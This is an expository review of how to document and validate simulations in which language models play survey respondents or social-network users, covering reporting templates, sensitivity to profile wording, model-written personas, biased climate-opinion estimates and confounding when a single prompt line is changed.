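ODD is a standard template for describing agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) extends it with five blocks of fields for simulations in which a language model decides what each individual does. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) divides such a simulation into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation (EASE). Sarangi and colleagues also wrote SiliSocS, software that runs a simulation from files describing these four parts.

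| Subject | ODD+LLM | EASE |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Source, content, exact template, how profiles vary, constraints on behaviour, whether the profile changes over time | Persona, as text or as a specially trained model |
| Instructions | Exact fixed text, order of components, position in system or user message | Static prompts and constraints |
| Model | Exact version, build identifier, provider, access date, sampling settings, numerical precision, training | Model used by each agent |
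| Memory | What the model stores and retrieves, how much history it receives, how the software shortens it | Memory structure and reasoning steps |
| Surroundings | State variables fed into each call, channel between agents | What each agent observes, how its actions take effect |
| Timing | Who acts when, whether calls run in parallel | Order of action, limits on actions, who is active |
| Reading the output | Extraction rule, validity test, retries, action after failure, failure rate | Translation of intended actions into permitted ones |
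| Checking the result | Human or other baseline, number of runs, variation, tests of prompt format | Reference scenario, questions put to agents during the run, later analysis |
| Purpose | ODD's existing purpose block | Question, hypotheses, predictions, runs, outputs, evaluation, refinement |

ODD+LLM covers individual model calls in more detail than EASE. It has 15 fields for each kind of call and specifies a separate entry for every model involved, including any that only wrote the profiles or classified the answers. EASE better documents how a study developed. Its software saves the final configuration, random seeds, event logs, agents' actions and evaluation files for each run, and a study file links them to the hypothesis they were meant to test.

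ODD+LLM is meant to let someone rebuild a simulation from its description alone. To show what can go wrong without it, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published game in which 24 simulated players repeatedly pair off and each choose one of two letters. A pair earns points for matching and loses points for differing, and over time the whole group settles on one letter. In the original study, the researchers instructed the model to act as an outside observer and predict what a player would choose.

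Downes and colleagues followed that instruction in their baseline version, and 35% of runs settled on the letter M. When they addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on M, in about 5 rounds rather than 16. In six other variations, such as listing a player's history in a different format, between 30% and 55% of runs settled on M, but with 20 runs per version these rates are not distinguishable from the baseline. The original paper included the crucial instruction, but it was easy to miss. Because the rebuilt game used a different model and settings, the original result may not have been equally sensitive to the prompt.

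The same researchers then examined how 28 published simulation studies built their prompts and interpreted the model's output. For 77% of the items they scored, a reader rebuilding the simulation would have had to guess at least part of the answer. No paper fully specified its main call to the model. Only one person did the scoring, so the percentage is approximate. Nobody has yet tested whether simulations are easier to rebuild when their papers follow ODD+LLM.

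EASE makes it easier to rerun a simulation and to change one part while keeping the others fixed, but even a complete configuration does not guarantee the same results. Sarangi and colleagues used EASE to reproduce a study of echo chambers, in which simulated people on a network adopt more extreme views and come to resemble their neighbours. On a network where a few people have most of the connections, polarization rose by 0.590, close to the original 0.584. On a random network it rose by 0.460, compared with 0.936 in the original. When they ran the original study's own code, the numbers also differed from the published ones, although the general pattern held.

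Changing one part of the simulation at a time showed which ones affected the results. The original simulation reminded each person of the opinion they had last expressed. Without the reminder, final polarization fell from 2.990 to 2.695 and opinions moved more than twice as much at each step. When a small Qwen model replaced GPT-4o-mini, neighbours no longer came to agree with one another.

In another study by the same team, a limit of 12 actions per turn hid the news feed's effect on activity. After the team raised the limit to 20, one recommendation algorithm produced 16.91 actions per turn, compared with 15.60 for a chronological feed. Few readers would think to ask about a limit on actions or a reminder in the prompt.

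Simulated surveys are simpler to record because each answer usually comes from a separate request and the respondents don't interact. Most of the fields on memory, surroundings and timing therefore need only a note that they don't apply, but the record still needs the fields on the profile, the model, the prompt and the reading of the output.

### Why the profile's exact wording belongs in the record

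A list of variables, such as "age, occupation and party", leaves out the profile's exact wording and format, which can change how the model behaves. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested the effect of format with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Pairs of GPT-5.2 players cooperated 98.2% of the time with plain profiles and 23.0% of the time with matched descriptive ones (95% confidence interval for the difference: 62 to 88 percentage points). Changing how the game was framed shifted cooperation by at most 19.3 points.

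Other models may hardly react. Downes and colleagues cite *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier version of the same research, for a difference of 76 points in one model but about 1 point in deepseek-v3. Researchers need to save the exact text because they can't know in advance how sensitive their model will be.

The content of a profile can matter as much as its format. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, published in October 2026, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos simulated a social network similar to Twitter and varied only the text of the profiles. They drew their respondents from the 2020 American National Election Studies, the survey series that Argyle and colleagues also used. One example profile describes a married 32-year-old woman from California who is "slightly liberal", a strong Democrat and a Biden voter.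 She loves scientists and journalists, hates the National Rifle Association and likes wine tasting.

The loves and hates in the profiles came from a survey item that asks people to rate groups and politicians from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more became "You love" that group or politician, and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate" them. If a respondent rated journalists at 89, the profile would not mention journalists, but at 90 it would say "You love journalists." Readers who know only that the profiles came from a respected survey could not guess these cutoffs.

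In the main experiment, 500 simulated users took part in 5,000 steps, and the researchers repeated each version ten times with GPT-4o-mini. At each step a user saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. A user who reposted something then saw the author's short public biography and decided whether to follow them. Half of the feed came from accounts the user followed, and the other half was weighted towards posts from the opposing party.

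The researchers removed political statements from the profiles in three cumulative stages, starting with the loves and hates, then the party identification, and finally the respondent's 2020 vote. Even the shortest profiles kept the respondent's ideology, the issues they considered most important, and all the demographic details and hobbies.

Before the simulated users interacted, each answered a questionnaire about the two parties. With full profiles, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one was 15 points wider than among the real respondents. Removing the loves and hates from the profiles brought the gap into line with the survey. But every simulated Democrat still called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats, until the researchers removed party identification as well.

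The network changed in a similar way. With full profiles, users formed almost no ties across party lines, even though the feed favoured posts from the other side. Removing both the party identification and the statements of loves and hates increased these ties the most. Removing the same information only from the public biographies had little effect, so the users' behaviour depended far more on their private instructions than on what they could see about others.

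To measure segregation, the researchers used the E-I index, where E is the number of ties between parties and I the number within them:

E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index is −1 when all ties are within parties and 0 when ties within and between parties are equally common. One benchmark is a study of American state legislators on Twitter, in which 21.5% of ties crossed party lines, giving an index of −0.57. A simulation that matched it would therefore still be strongly divided. Simulated Republicans approached the benchmark when their profiles left out loves, hates and party identification. Simulated Democrats did so only when their profiles also left out their 2020 vote, but the gap in party ratings was then smaller than in the real survey.

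No version of the profiles matched all the human data, but a researcher who used only one benchmark could present several versions as validated. The benchmarks are also imperfect because they describe legislators and people who follow politicians, who are probably more partisan than ordinary users. The finding that the profiles drove the segregation does not depend on the benchmarks, and it held for the three other models tested.

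Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the cause is salience. A survey records an opinion on every question, including those the respondent rarely thinks about, and a profile turns each opinion into an instruction that is always active. Political polarization stayed the same when they added a harmless detail to the profiles, giving half the users "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer".

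Three of the eight items on their reporting checklist cover what to record. Researchers should publish the profile word for word, with the rules and thresholds that produced each statement. They should report a user's private profile separately from what other users see, and state which attributes are meant to act as instructions.

The other five items are tests. Researchers should remove parts of the profile to see what changes, reword the profile, compare the results with several sets of human data and repeat the work with several models. Finally, they should vary whatever they want to draw conclusions about. Someone who blames a platform's design for polarization, for example, has to change the design and keep the profiles fixed.

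### When a model writes the profile

Many researchers and companies have a model write the profiles, because rich descriptions of real people are expensive and raise privacy problems. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects the answers. The researchers generated about a million profiles with six openly available models, then used the profiles to simulate three American presidential elections and answers to 500 opinion questions.

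The simplest profiles contained only facts such as age, sex, race and state, in combinations drawn from census data. For the next level, a model added details such as income and occupation from fixed lists. It then added personality, lifestyle and political views. For the most elaborate profiles, it wrote a free-form description of the person based on the census facts.

When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the profiles and cast the votes for the 2024 election, profiles with only census facts came closest to the real result. Each addition to the profiles moved the simulated electorate further left, and with the free descriptions every state voted Democratic. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 also drifted left, although those results were probably in the models' training data. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the profiles and another voted. Yi-34B leaned right instead, so the direction of the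 error can depend on the model.

The profiles partly explain this. Li and colleagues found that the more a model wrote, the more positive and subjective the descriptions became. The descriptions often used words like "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Simulated respondents based on these profiles also increasingly preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one without such features, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

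The researchers' template could also introduce error, because at the level that includes political views, the model had to fill in each person's ideology and party. If a model sets the share of Democrats among the simulated people, it brings back the skewed mix that silicon sampling was meant to correct.

The record should state where each line in a profile came from, whether a survey answer, a census table, the researcher or a model. For lines written by a model, it should also include the model's version and prompt. Choosing the profile's variables is a separate problem, which is particularly important for climate opinion.

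### A complete record of one answer

Some researchers already publish records of this kind. In behavioural science, they can use GUIDE-LLM, a checklist with 14 core items. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces its instructions, which tell researchers to write "N/A" where an item does not apply. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed version. That paper lists the model identifiers, access dates and settings. It also states that no history passed between requests and that the names used to call the models may later refer to something else.

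The record below also includes the exact text of everything the model received. The model, question and answer are invented. The question and profile come from the earlier example about the main street.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To try out a question for a town consultation; not an estimate of residents' opinion |
| Task of the AI | Generating the answer of one simulated respondent |
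| Human respondents | None |
| Model and version | Example-LM 3, release of 14 August 2026, called by its dated identifier |
| Build identifier | Not supplied by the provider |
| Access | Direct request to the provider's programming interface, version 2 |
| Date and time | 12 October 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; top-p 1.0; limit of 20 output tokens; seed 17; step-by-step reasoning off |
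| Additions to the model | No fine-tuning, web search or retrieved documents |
| Memory | None; each run was a new request |
| System instructions | "Answer as the person described. Reply with Yes or No only." |
| Profile | "I am 67 and I own a hardware shop on the main street." |
| Origin of the profile | Written by the researcher to represent a trader likely to object; not based on a real person |
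| Question | "Should the town close its main street to cars on Saturdays? Yes or No?" |
| Order of the text | Instructions in the system message; profile, blank line and question in the user message |
| Run | Number 7 of 20 identical requests |
| Raw answer | "No." |
| Reading rule | Ignore capitals and the final full stop; accept only "yes" or "no" |
| Retries | Up to two identical requests after an invalid answer, then record as missing; none needed in 20 runs |
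| Recorded answer | No |
| All runs | 17 No, 3 Yes |
| Test of wording | Same facts as a list ("Age: 67. Occupation: owner of hardware shop, main street."): 14 No, 6 Yes |
| Human check | The researcher read all 40 raw answers |
| Comparison with people | None |
| Known limits | One profile and one model; nothing here shows how real shop owners would answer |
| Files | Script, both prompts and all raw answers, stored with this record |

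The raw answer and the recorded answer need separate rows because software can change an answer when recording it. Suppose the model had replied "No, unless deliveries can continue". Under this reading rule, the software would reject the answer and ask again, and conditional opinions would gradually disappear from the data. Under a looser rule, it would read only the first word and record a plain "No". The two rules could produce different percentages from the same model.

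The row for all runs shows that the model sometimes answered "Yes" with this profile, which a single answer would not have shown. The wording test shows a small shift that could easily be chance with 20 runs of each version. Because the full text is available, anyone can write a counterfactual prompt by changing the age or the location of the shop.

AAPOR's code clearly calls for fewer than half of these rows. Those it calls for include the task, the absence of human respondents, the date, the question, the human check and the limits. A pollster could argue that the code doesn't require the model's version, the settings, the profile or the retries.

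In a silicon sample of 2,000 people, most rows of this table would be the same for everybody, so the researchers could state them once and add a data file with one line per run, containing the profile, the raw answer and the recorded answer.

### Secrecy, privacy and changing models

A company such as Aaru has a reason to hide its prompts and its method of building profiles, since competitors could copy them. Rothschild and colleagues accept that researchers who buy a simulation may not know what is inside it. They ask these researchers to report what they can, state what is unknown and link to the vendor's documentation. If the vendor does not disclose details of its model, the researchers may skip the questions about the model and prompts. This is fair to the customer, but it means that researchers who use the most secretive vendors have to report the least. The task force can only encourage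 vendors to be more open and researchers to consider openness when they choose a vendor.

A record can be useful even if the public never sees it. Under AAPOR's code, a member who faces a formal investigation must provide enough detail for a fellow researcher to evaluate the study. A company could show its full record to an investigator or an independent reviewer and publish only a summary. To do this, it must save the record when it runs the simulation, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the settings and raw answers later.

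Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding part of a record. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), each profile consisted of a real Baltimore resident's answers to a 2025 survey, including whether they owned or rented their home and how serious a problem illegal drugs were in their neighbourhood. A few dozen such answers could identify someone even without a name. Under AAPOR's code, members may not release potentially identifying information without participants' permission, and should consider what readily available AI tools could work out from it.

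The researchers in the Baltimore study published the prompt's fixed wording and an abridged example. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) describes a similar compromise, a plan to release the code and combined results but leave the original survey files with the organisations that provide them. If researchers also publish the rules that turn survey answers into sentences, anyone with permission to use the survey can rebuild the profiles. Other readers can check the wording but not the individual profiles.

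A complete public record may still describe a model that no longer exists. Providers withdraw old models and sometimes change current ones without announcing it. A build identifier would help detect these changes, but Downes and colleagues found none in the 28 papers they examined, and their own provider did not supply one. Their worked example describes its model identifier as dated, but the printed identifier contains no date. Researchers can reduce the problem by using an open model and keeping a copy, which is possible with the models in Li and colleagues' study. With a commercial model, the saved raw answers may eventually be the only evidence of what it produced.

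A thoroughly documented simulation can still be bad. Sarangi and colleagues warn that an explicit configuration is not necessarily valid, because researchers can write prompts that reveal the result they hope to find. Li and colleagues published their profiles, templates and prompts, including an instruction to the model to be objective and avoid "overly politically correct views". With the most detailed profiles, the model still predicted that the Democrats would win every state. The documentation lets readers see that a model had invented almost everything about the voters beyond a few census facts, but it does not improve the forecast.

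## Simulated American opinion on global warming

In an early test of simulated American opinion on global warming, nearly all the simulated people believed it was happening when their profiles contained only facts such as age, sex and ethnicity. When the researchers added what each person thought about the subject to the same profiles, the share fell close to the real figure of about 73%. The variables that make simulated climate opinion accurate often nearly reveal the opinion being simulated, a problem that persisted in later studies with newer models.

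### Two profiles for the same people

In *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?*, Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer as the people surveyed in the 2017 and 2021 rounds of Climate Change in the American Mind, a national survey run by Yale and George Mason universities. Both models are now obsolete, but the experiment still clearly shows how much the choice of variables matters.

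George Mason University's summary of the study, published in 2024 under the same title, describes the two kinds of profile. A prompt with the shorter kind began with "You are a Black female aged between 30-44", followed by a question about whether global warming is happening. The longer kind added three covariates, or variables related to the answer: how important the person considered global warming, how often they discussed it with family and friends, and whether they were aware that scientists agree about it.

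The shorter profiles were enough to reproduce how people had voted for president, but not their opinions on global warming. With the longer profiles, GPT-4 matched the real respondent's answer 53% to 91% of the time, depending on the question, and did better than GPT-3.5.

Splinter's *Why Ask People What They Think About Climate Change*, a hostile news article that quotes the study at length, reports that the models' accuracy on whether global warming is happening peaked at 85% and fell to 75% once they could also answer "don't know". About 73% of Americans said yes, so the models' best result with three options was only slightly better than that of a program that answered yes for everybody. Unlike such a program, GPT-4 did produce some doubters, but it answered "no" more often than the real respondents in both years.

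The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for the public overall. Even with the longer profiles, GPT-4 underestimated how many Black Americans believe that global warming is happening. *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported a similar underestimate of their worry about it. Black Americans are generally more concerned about climate change than other groups, so an organisation relying on the simulation would have missed some of the most concerned people in the country.

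### Errors that depend on several traits at once

In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at such groups. They had six models answer 20 questions as each of 978 respondents from the December 2024 round of the same survey. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 and four small open models, Llama-3, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma-3.

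The profiles that the researchers called "demographics" left out climate attitudes but included ideology and party. One example describes a 40-year-old white man with a degree and a high income who lives in the West, is religious, considers himself "somewhat conservative" and identifies as a Republican. Party and ideology are good predictors of an American's views on climate, so this profile contains much more relevant information than "a Black female aged between 30-44". Two studies that both report results for "demographics only" may have given their models quite different profiles.

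To compare questions with different answer scales, Kim and colleagues converted every answer to a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for greater concern or support for action. They then calculated

gap = model's answer − respondent's answer

A positive gap means the model overestimated the person's concern. With the other traits held constant, the gap was 0.030 higher for Black respondents than for white ones and 0.021 lower for women than for men. It was also lower for liberals (by 0.029) and very conservative people (by 0.077) than for moderates. These differences are modest, between 2% and 8% of the full scale.

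Combinations of traits produced larger errors. In the survey, white and Hispanic women were more concerned than men of the same group, while Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. In the simulations, women were more concerned than men in all three groups. The models understated the difference between the sexes among white respondents and reversed it among Black respondents. Checking the models' accuracy only for women as a whole would not have revealed these errors, because most of the women in the sample were white.

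The most extreme case was very conservative Black respondents, among whom the models underestimated men's concern by 0.19 and overestimated women's by 0.05. But the sample had only 105 Black respondents and 89 very conservative ones, so very few people can have been both. Kim and colleagues also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, and describe their findings as exploratory. The figures for the smallest groups may be mostly chance, but the reversed gender difference among Black respondents is a reason to check for such errors in a larger sample.

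The most useful test for anyone reading a simulated poll removed information from the profiles. When the models received only a person's gender, the error for women went from −0.021 to +0.135. The models overestimated Black respondents' concern when given full profiles but underestimated it when given only race. A claim such as "language models underestimate women's concern about the climate" can therefore be true with one profile and false with another, even for the same model and the same women.

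This may help explain why Lee and colleagues found an underestimate for Black Americans and Kim and colleagues found an overestimate. Kim and colleagues instead say that the models underestimated Black men and overestimated Black women, so the overall direction depends on how many of each are in the sample. That seems insufficient, because two national surveys are unlikely to differ much in their share of women. The studies also used different models, survey years and variables, and any of these could have changed the direction. The problem persists. Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that simulated copies of real respondents were especially prone to error for Black adults and Republicans.

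The choice of model mattered as much as the profile. On whether global warming is happening, the human respondents averaged 2.59, and none gave a value above 3. Llama-3 answered 3 for all 977 profiles, regardless of party or ideology. GPT-5 averaged 2.88 and Gemma-3 averaged 2.02. The published table also lists a few answers of 5 and 6, probably because the system instructions required a number from 1 to 6 for every question. Any of these invalid answers left in the analysis would have slightly inflated the models' apparent concern.

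### A success in 125 countries, and its revision

In January, a month after Kim and colleagues' paper, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) published a much more optimistic result in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. They reported that the best of four models could predict climate perceptions across 125 countries with an average error of about 5 percentage points, and suggested that models could be an alternative to costly surveys in richer countries.

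A global survey of almost 130,000 people asked whether they would give 1% of their household income to address climate change, and how many others in their country they thought would do so. Most people were willing, but they greatly underestimated how many others were. Powdthavee and Geiger gave each model facts about a country and asked it to estimate how willing people there thought others were. Claude 3.5 Haiku performed best.

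Besides the small error, the preprint reported a correlation of 0.77 between Claude's results and the survey. This was a correlation between two gaps:

surveyed gap = W − P

predicted gap = W − P̂

W is the share of people who are willing, P is the share that people think are willing, and P̂ is the model's estimate of P. The actual gap (between W and P) and the simulated gap (between W and P̂) both use the same surveyed W, so they would rise and fall together even if P̂ contained no information about P. The published standard deviations (12.5 points for W, 7.4 for P and 8.7 for the actual gap) imply that using one fixed number as P̂ for every country would produce a correlation of about 0.8, so Claude's 0.77 was no better than using a fixed number.

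The version of the study published in October reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) compared P̂ with P directly and added the fixed guess as a benchmark.

| Information Claude received | Average error, in points | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Country name | 7.56 | −0.11 |
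| Country name and surveyed willingness | 5.35 | 0.52 |
| All available facts, including surveyed willingness | 5.06 | 0.51 |
| None (a fixed guess of 41.31% for every country) | 5.44 | Undefined |

Facts about a country's age structure, education, religion, wealth, inequality and temperature added almost nothing. Without the surveyed willingness, none of the four models could distinguish countries with higher perceptions from those with lower ones. With it, Claude's estimates were only slightly closer than the fixed guess, and a simple regression on that one variable was more accurate than Claude, with an error of 4.03 points.

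Powdthavee and Geiger also used counterfactual prompts to test what the models relied on. Swapping country names made little difference. Exchanging high and low willingness figures reduced Claude's correlation from 0.47 to 0.24 and GPT-4o mini's to about zero. In a further test, a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first had to estimate each country's willingness. Its estimates were off by almost 35 points on average and had no relationship to the surveyed figures. When these estimates were used in the second step, the error in perceived willingness was 17.35 points, compared with 8.47 when the model received the surveyed figures. The method therefore fails in countries without a survey, where it would have been most useful.

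The small errors in this study do not contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that simulated groups were distorted. People's guesses about others vary little from country to country, so an estimate near 41% is close to the truth almost everywhere. Kim and colleagues examined differences between groups, which estimates near the average get wrong. Claude's estimates clustered near the average too, with only about half the spread of the surveyed figures. Powdthavee and Geiger also gave the models a climate survey result that was strongly correlated with the answer, whereas Kim and colleagues gave theirs no climate attitudes.

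### When the profile contains the answer

A simulation is circular when the profile includes information so close to the question that it largely determines the answer. The longer profiles in Lee and colleagues' study have this problem. Someone who considers global warming extremely important almost certainly believes that it is happening, so a model given the first fact has little left to predict. Kim and colleagues excluded such variables for this reason, and because organisations rarely have this information about the people they want to simulate.

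Circularity is a matter of degree. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, developed a measure for finding the most informative attributes in a profile, and it can also show how close an attribute comes to giving the answer away. For an attribute a and an answer Y, it is

predictive gain = I(a; Y) / H(Y)

The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about a person's answer before anything is known about them. The mutual information I(a; Y) is how much knowing the attribute a reduces that uncertainty. The gain ranges from 0, when the attribute doesn't help predict the answer, to 1, when it fully determines the answer.

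In an invented survey of 50 women and 50 men, 73 people believe that global warming is happening, including 76% of the women and 70% of the men. Knowing a person's sex removes only 0.4% of the uncertainty about whether they believe it. If 60 people consider global warming important, and all of them believe it is happening while only 13 of the other 40 do, knowing whether a person considers it important removes 57% of the uncertainty. A model given that answer could look very accurate while doing little more than repeating it.

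In the surveys Wang and colleagues studied, on party preference, immigration and religion, the typical attribute removed between 1% and 2% of the uncertainty about a respondent's answer. The most informative fifth of the attributes carried about half of the information. A company that advertises profiles with 100 attributes may therefore be relying on a handful of them, and if one is nearly a copy of the question, the others add little.

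Including attitudes close to the question is sometimes reasonable. An organisation that has already surveyed people about the climate may want to estimate how the same people would answer a question the survey left out. George Mason University points out that a language model can interpret the wording of a new question, which an ordinary regression cannot do. The estimate would still depend on the original survey, and the organisation should say so. It should also compare the model with a regression that uses the same variables, on questions that people have answered. In the 125-country study, Claude did worse than the regression in this comparison.

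### Why profiles have too much influence

Models rely on profiles much more than they should, even when the profile contains no near copy of the question. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, call this over-determination. They built 14,000 profiles from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each person, and the researchers compared the models' answers with that person's own.

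People with the same profile disagree, so Suchecki and Florès divided the variation in answers into a part the profile could predict and a part it could not. The table sets the total variation in the human answers at 1. Suchecki and Florès report the first row directly, and the other two rows follow from their figures.

| Variation in answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
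| Predictable from the profile | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not predictable from the profile | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The profile accounted for about a fifth of the variation in real people's answers and around 70% of the variation in the models' answers, which varied less overall. The simulated answers were closer than real people's answers to the typical answer for a profile, but they correlated with the answers of the particular person described at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Asking the same model again did not make up for the missing individual variation, because the variation between repeated runs was only 12% as large as the unpredictable variation in the human answers.

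The table also helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues found that simulated climate answers varied 27.9% less than real ones, and described the models as compressing American opinion. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Pew, 2026) reports that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers nearly universal. Both can happen in the same data. If simulated Republicans all give one answer and simulated Democrats all give another, the parties look further apart than they are, while the disagreement within each party disappears.

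This doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because Kim and colleagues found that the differences between groups had shrunk as well. That may be partly because they averaged six very different models. On the cause of global warming, GPT-5's answers varied more than real people's (standard deviations of 1.55 and 1.28). Llama-3's standard deviation was 0.11, meaning it gave almost everyone the same answer, which left almost no difference between groups. The settings also removed some individual variation, because all the models except GPT-5 ran at a temperature of 0 and answered once per profile, so two people with identical profiles would normally receive identical answers.

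Suchecki and Florès found that the profile attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. In a simulation of climate opinion, a line saying that someone cares about nature could therefore outweigh the rest of their profile. A line about feeling powerless might do the same if the question was whether people can control climate change.

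When the researchers withheld the dominant attribute, the second most influential one became dominant for 13 of the 15 questions. Withholding the top three removed about half of the variation that the profile had explained, and the models then relied on a few of the remaining attributes. A researcher who deletes "considers global warming important" to avoid circularity may therefore find that "Republican" determines the answer instead.

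### Whether a longer profile helps

A longer profile usually makes a simulated person's answers more accurate. Wang and colleagues tested eleven models on the three survey subjects and on Chinese social media posts about a corporate scandal, adding attributes to the profiles in stages. Accuracy rose with diminishing returns, and larger models made better use of the extra detail. None of the tasks concerned climate, but some covered other contested subjects.

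Choosing the right attributes mattered more than adding many. A random half of the available attributes carried less than half of the predictive information, while a half selected to favour informative attributes carried about 80%. The researchers needed the real answers to identify the informative attributes, so someone simulating an unsurveyed population would have to guess which ones to use.

Simulating individuals more accurately does not always make the simulated population more accurate. In 26% of the steps that Wang and colleagues examined in detail, one kind of accuracy improved while the other got worse. For example, when they doubled the number of attributes in profiles for a question about immigration, one model matched more individuals correctly, but its excess of "quite good" answers grew from 4 percentage points to 13. Individual errors in opposite directions can cancel each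 other in the total, and correcting only one of them then makes the total less accurate.

Extra detail can also make the individual answers less accurate. For its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight gave GPT-5 people's actual voting history and their answer to a relevant attitude question. The simulation still did not consistently reproduce the survey results, and the extra information sometimes reduced accuracy. Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people, but Wang and colleagues, who have no such interest, also saw accuracy fall at some stages.

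Simulating more people doesn't compensate for a poor profile. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the results stopped improving after about 50 to 100 simulated people.

### How to read a simulated percentage

Suppose a company reports that 74% of simulated Americans believe global warming is happening. This is close to the figure from real surveys, but there are several ways to arrive at it. If the profiles included people's real answers about how important global warming is, the 74% largely reflects those answers. If the profiles included party but no climate attitudes, the model may have answered "yes" for every Democrat and independent and "no" for every Republican. The total would then be right only because about a quarter of the profiles were Republican, and the figures for each party would be badly wrong.

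A reader needs the full list of variables to tell these cases apart, because "demographics" may or may not include party and ideology. The reader also needs the date of any survey that supplied climate attitudes. If those attitudes date from 2021, the simulation mostly reflects opinion in 2021, even if the company ran it yesterday with a new model.

If 99% of a simulated party or age group agree, this suggests that the profile has determined the answer, even when the national total looks plausible. Readers should also know whether "don't know" was an option and how the study treated real respondents who chose it. Kim and colleagues dropped respondents who had said "don't know" and did not offer that answer to the models, so their results cannot show how well a model represents undecided people.

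Finally, the company should report what someone could have predicted from the same variables without a language model. For a question that people have already answered, this takes a few minutes with a regression or a table of past results. If the simple method gives 73% and the simulation gives 74%, the simulation has added little. If nobody has asked real people a similar question, there is nothing to compare the 74% with, and a more detailed profile cannot make up for that.

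## What else changes when one line of a prompt is changed

Changing one element of a prompt shows how the answer depends on that element only if nothing else that matters changes with it. But no prompt describes a person or situation completely, and a model's answer also depends on what the text implies about the details it leaves out. Changing one line can change those implications too.

### How a higher price changes the shop

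In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025, first posted in 2023), Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini whether a grocery shopper would buy a product at a stated price. They tested 40 common products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. Each prompt gave one price and didn't mention that other prompts gave different ones. This blind design is standard with human participants, who might otherwise try to give the answer the researcher wants.

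The researchers asked 991 Americans the same questions, and fewer of them would buy as the price rose. In the simulation, purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero, which is rare in real shops.

To find out why, they had the model fill in facts the prompt left open. When they raised the stated price, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand, and a later expiry date.

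Suppose a prompt offers a pack of Coca-Cola for $11.56, when the regular price is $8.26. In the text the model learned from, expensive packs tend to appear with expensive shops, expensive rivals and customers who are used to paying that much. The prompt doesn't specify any of these, so the stated price makes them more probable. The model then generates a decision that fits the whole situation, in which $11.56 may not seem high. So a researcher who changes the price to study what happens when a shop raises it has also changed the simulated shop and customer.

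A comparison is confounded when something other than the variable of interest differs between the two versions and also affects the answer. In a human experiment, random assignment prevents this, because participants' habits and memories exist before they see a price. A simulated customer has no past until the model generates one, and the price in the prompt may influence what it generates. The evidence that this caused the strange demand curve is indirect, since the model filled in the blanks and simulated the purchases in separate requests, but the explanation is plausible.

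### Attempts to hold everything else constant

An obvious remedy is to state the missing facts. Gui and Toubia first generated 500 customers for each product, with details such as age, income and household size, and showed the same customers every price. The results moved closer to the human results but still differed, because the prompt did not specify the shop or the competing products.

For Coca-Cola, they then fixed the price of a competing brand at $8.26. The simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real customers often don't notice the other price, or prefer one brand anyway. Stating the competitor's price removed one source of confounding but gave that price far more influence than it has in a real shop.

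Adding more personal detail had a similar drawback. With 14 demographic facts in the profile, the simulated purchase rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. The researchers then added traits such as risk aversion, numeracy and environmental attitudes, and by 25 traits the error was back up to 20.3 points. They added the traits in only one order, so the figures don't show which ones raised the error.

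Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity. "The product is priced at $11.56" can mean that someone set the price to $11.56 and left everything else alone, or that the customer is in a shop where it happens to cost $11.56. In the notation of causal inference, these are different quantities:

P(purchase | do(price = 11.56)) and P(purchase | price = 11.56)

No model, however capable, can answer both questions correctly if the researcher uses the same prompt for both, because it receives the same text each time. Adding detail can allow more interpretations. One example mentions a price, a soda tax, the drink's sugar content and an article the customer has read about sugar and health. The researcher might be testing the effect of the price, the article or the sugar label, and nothing in the prompt indicates which.

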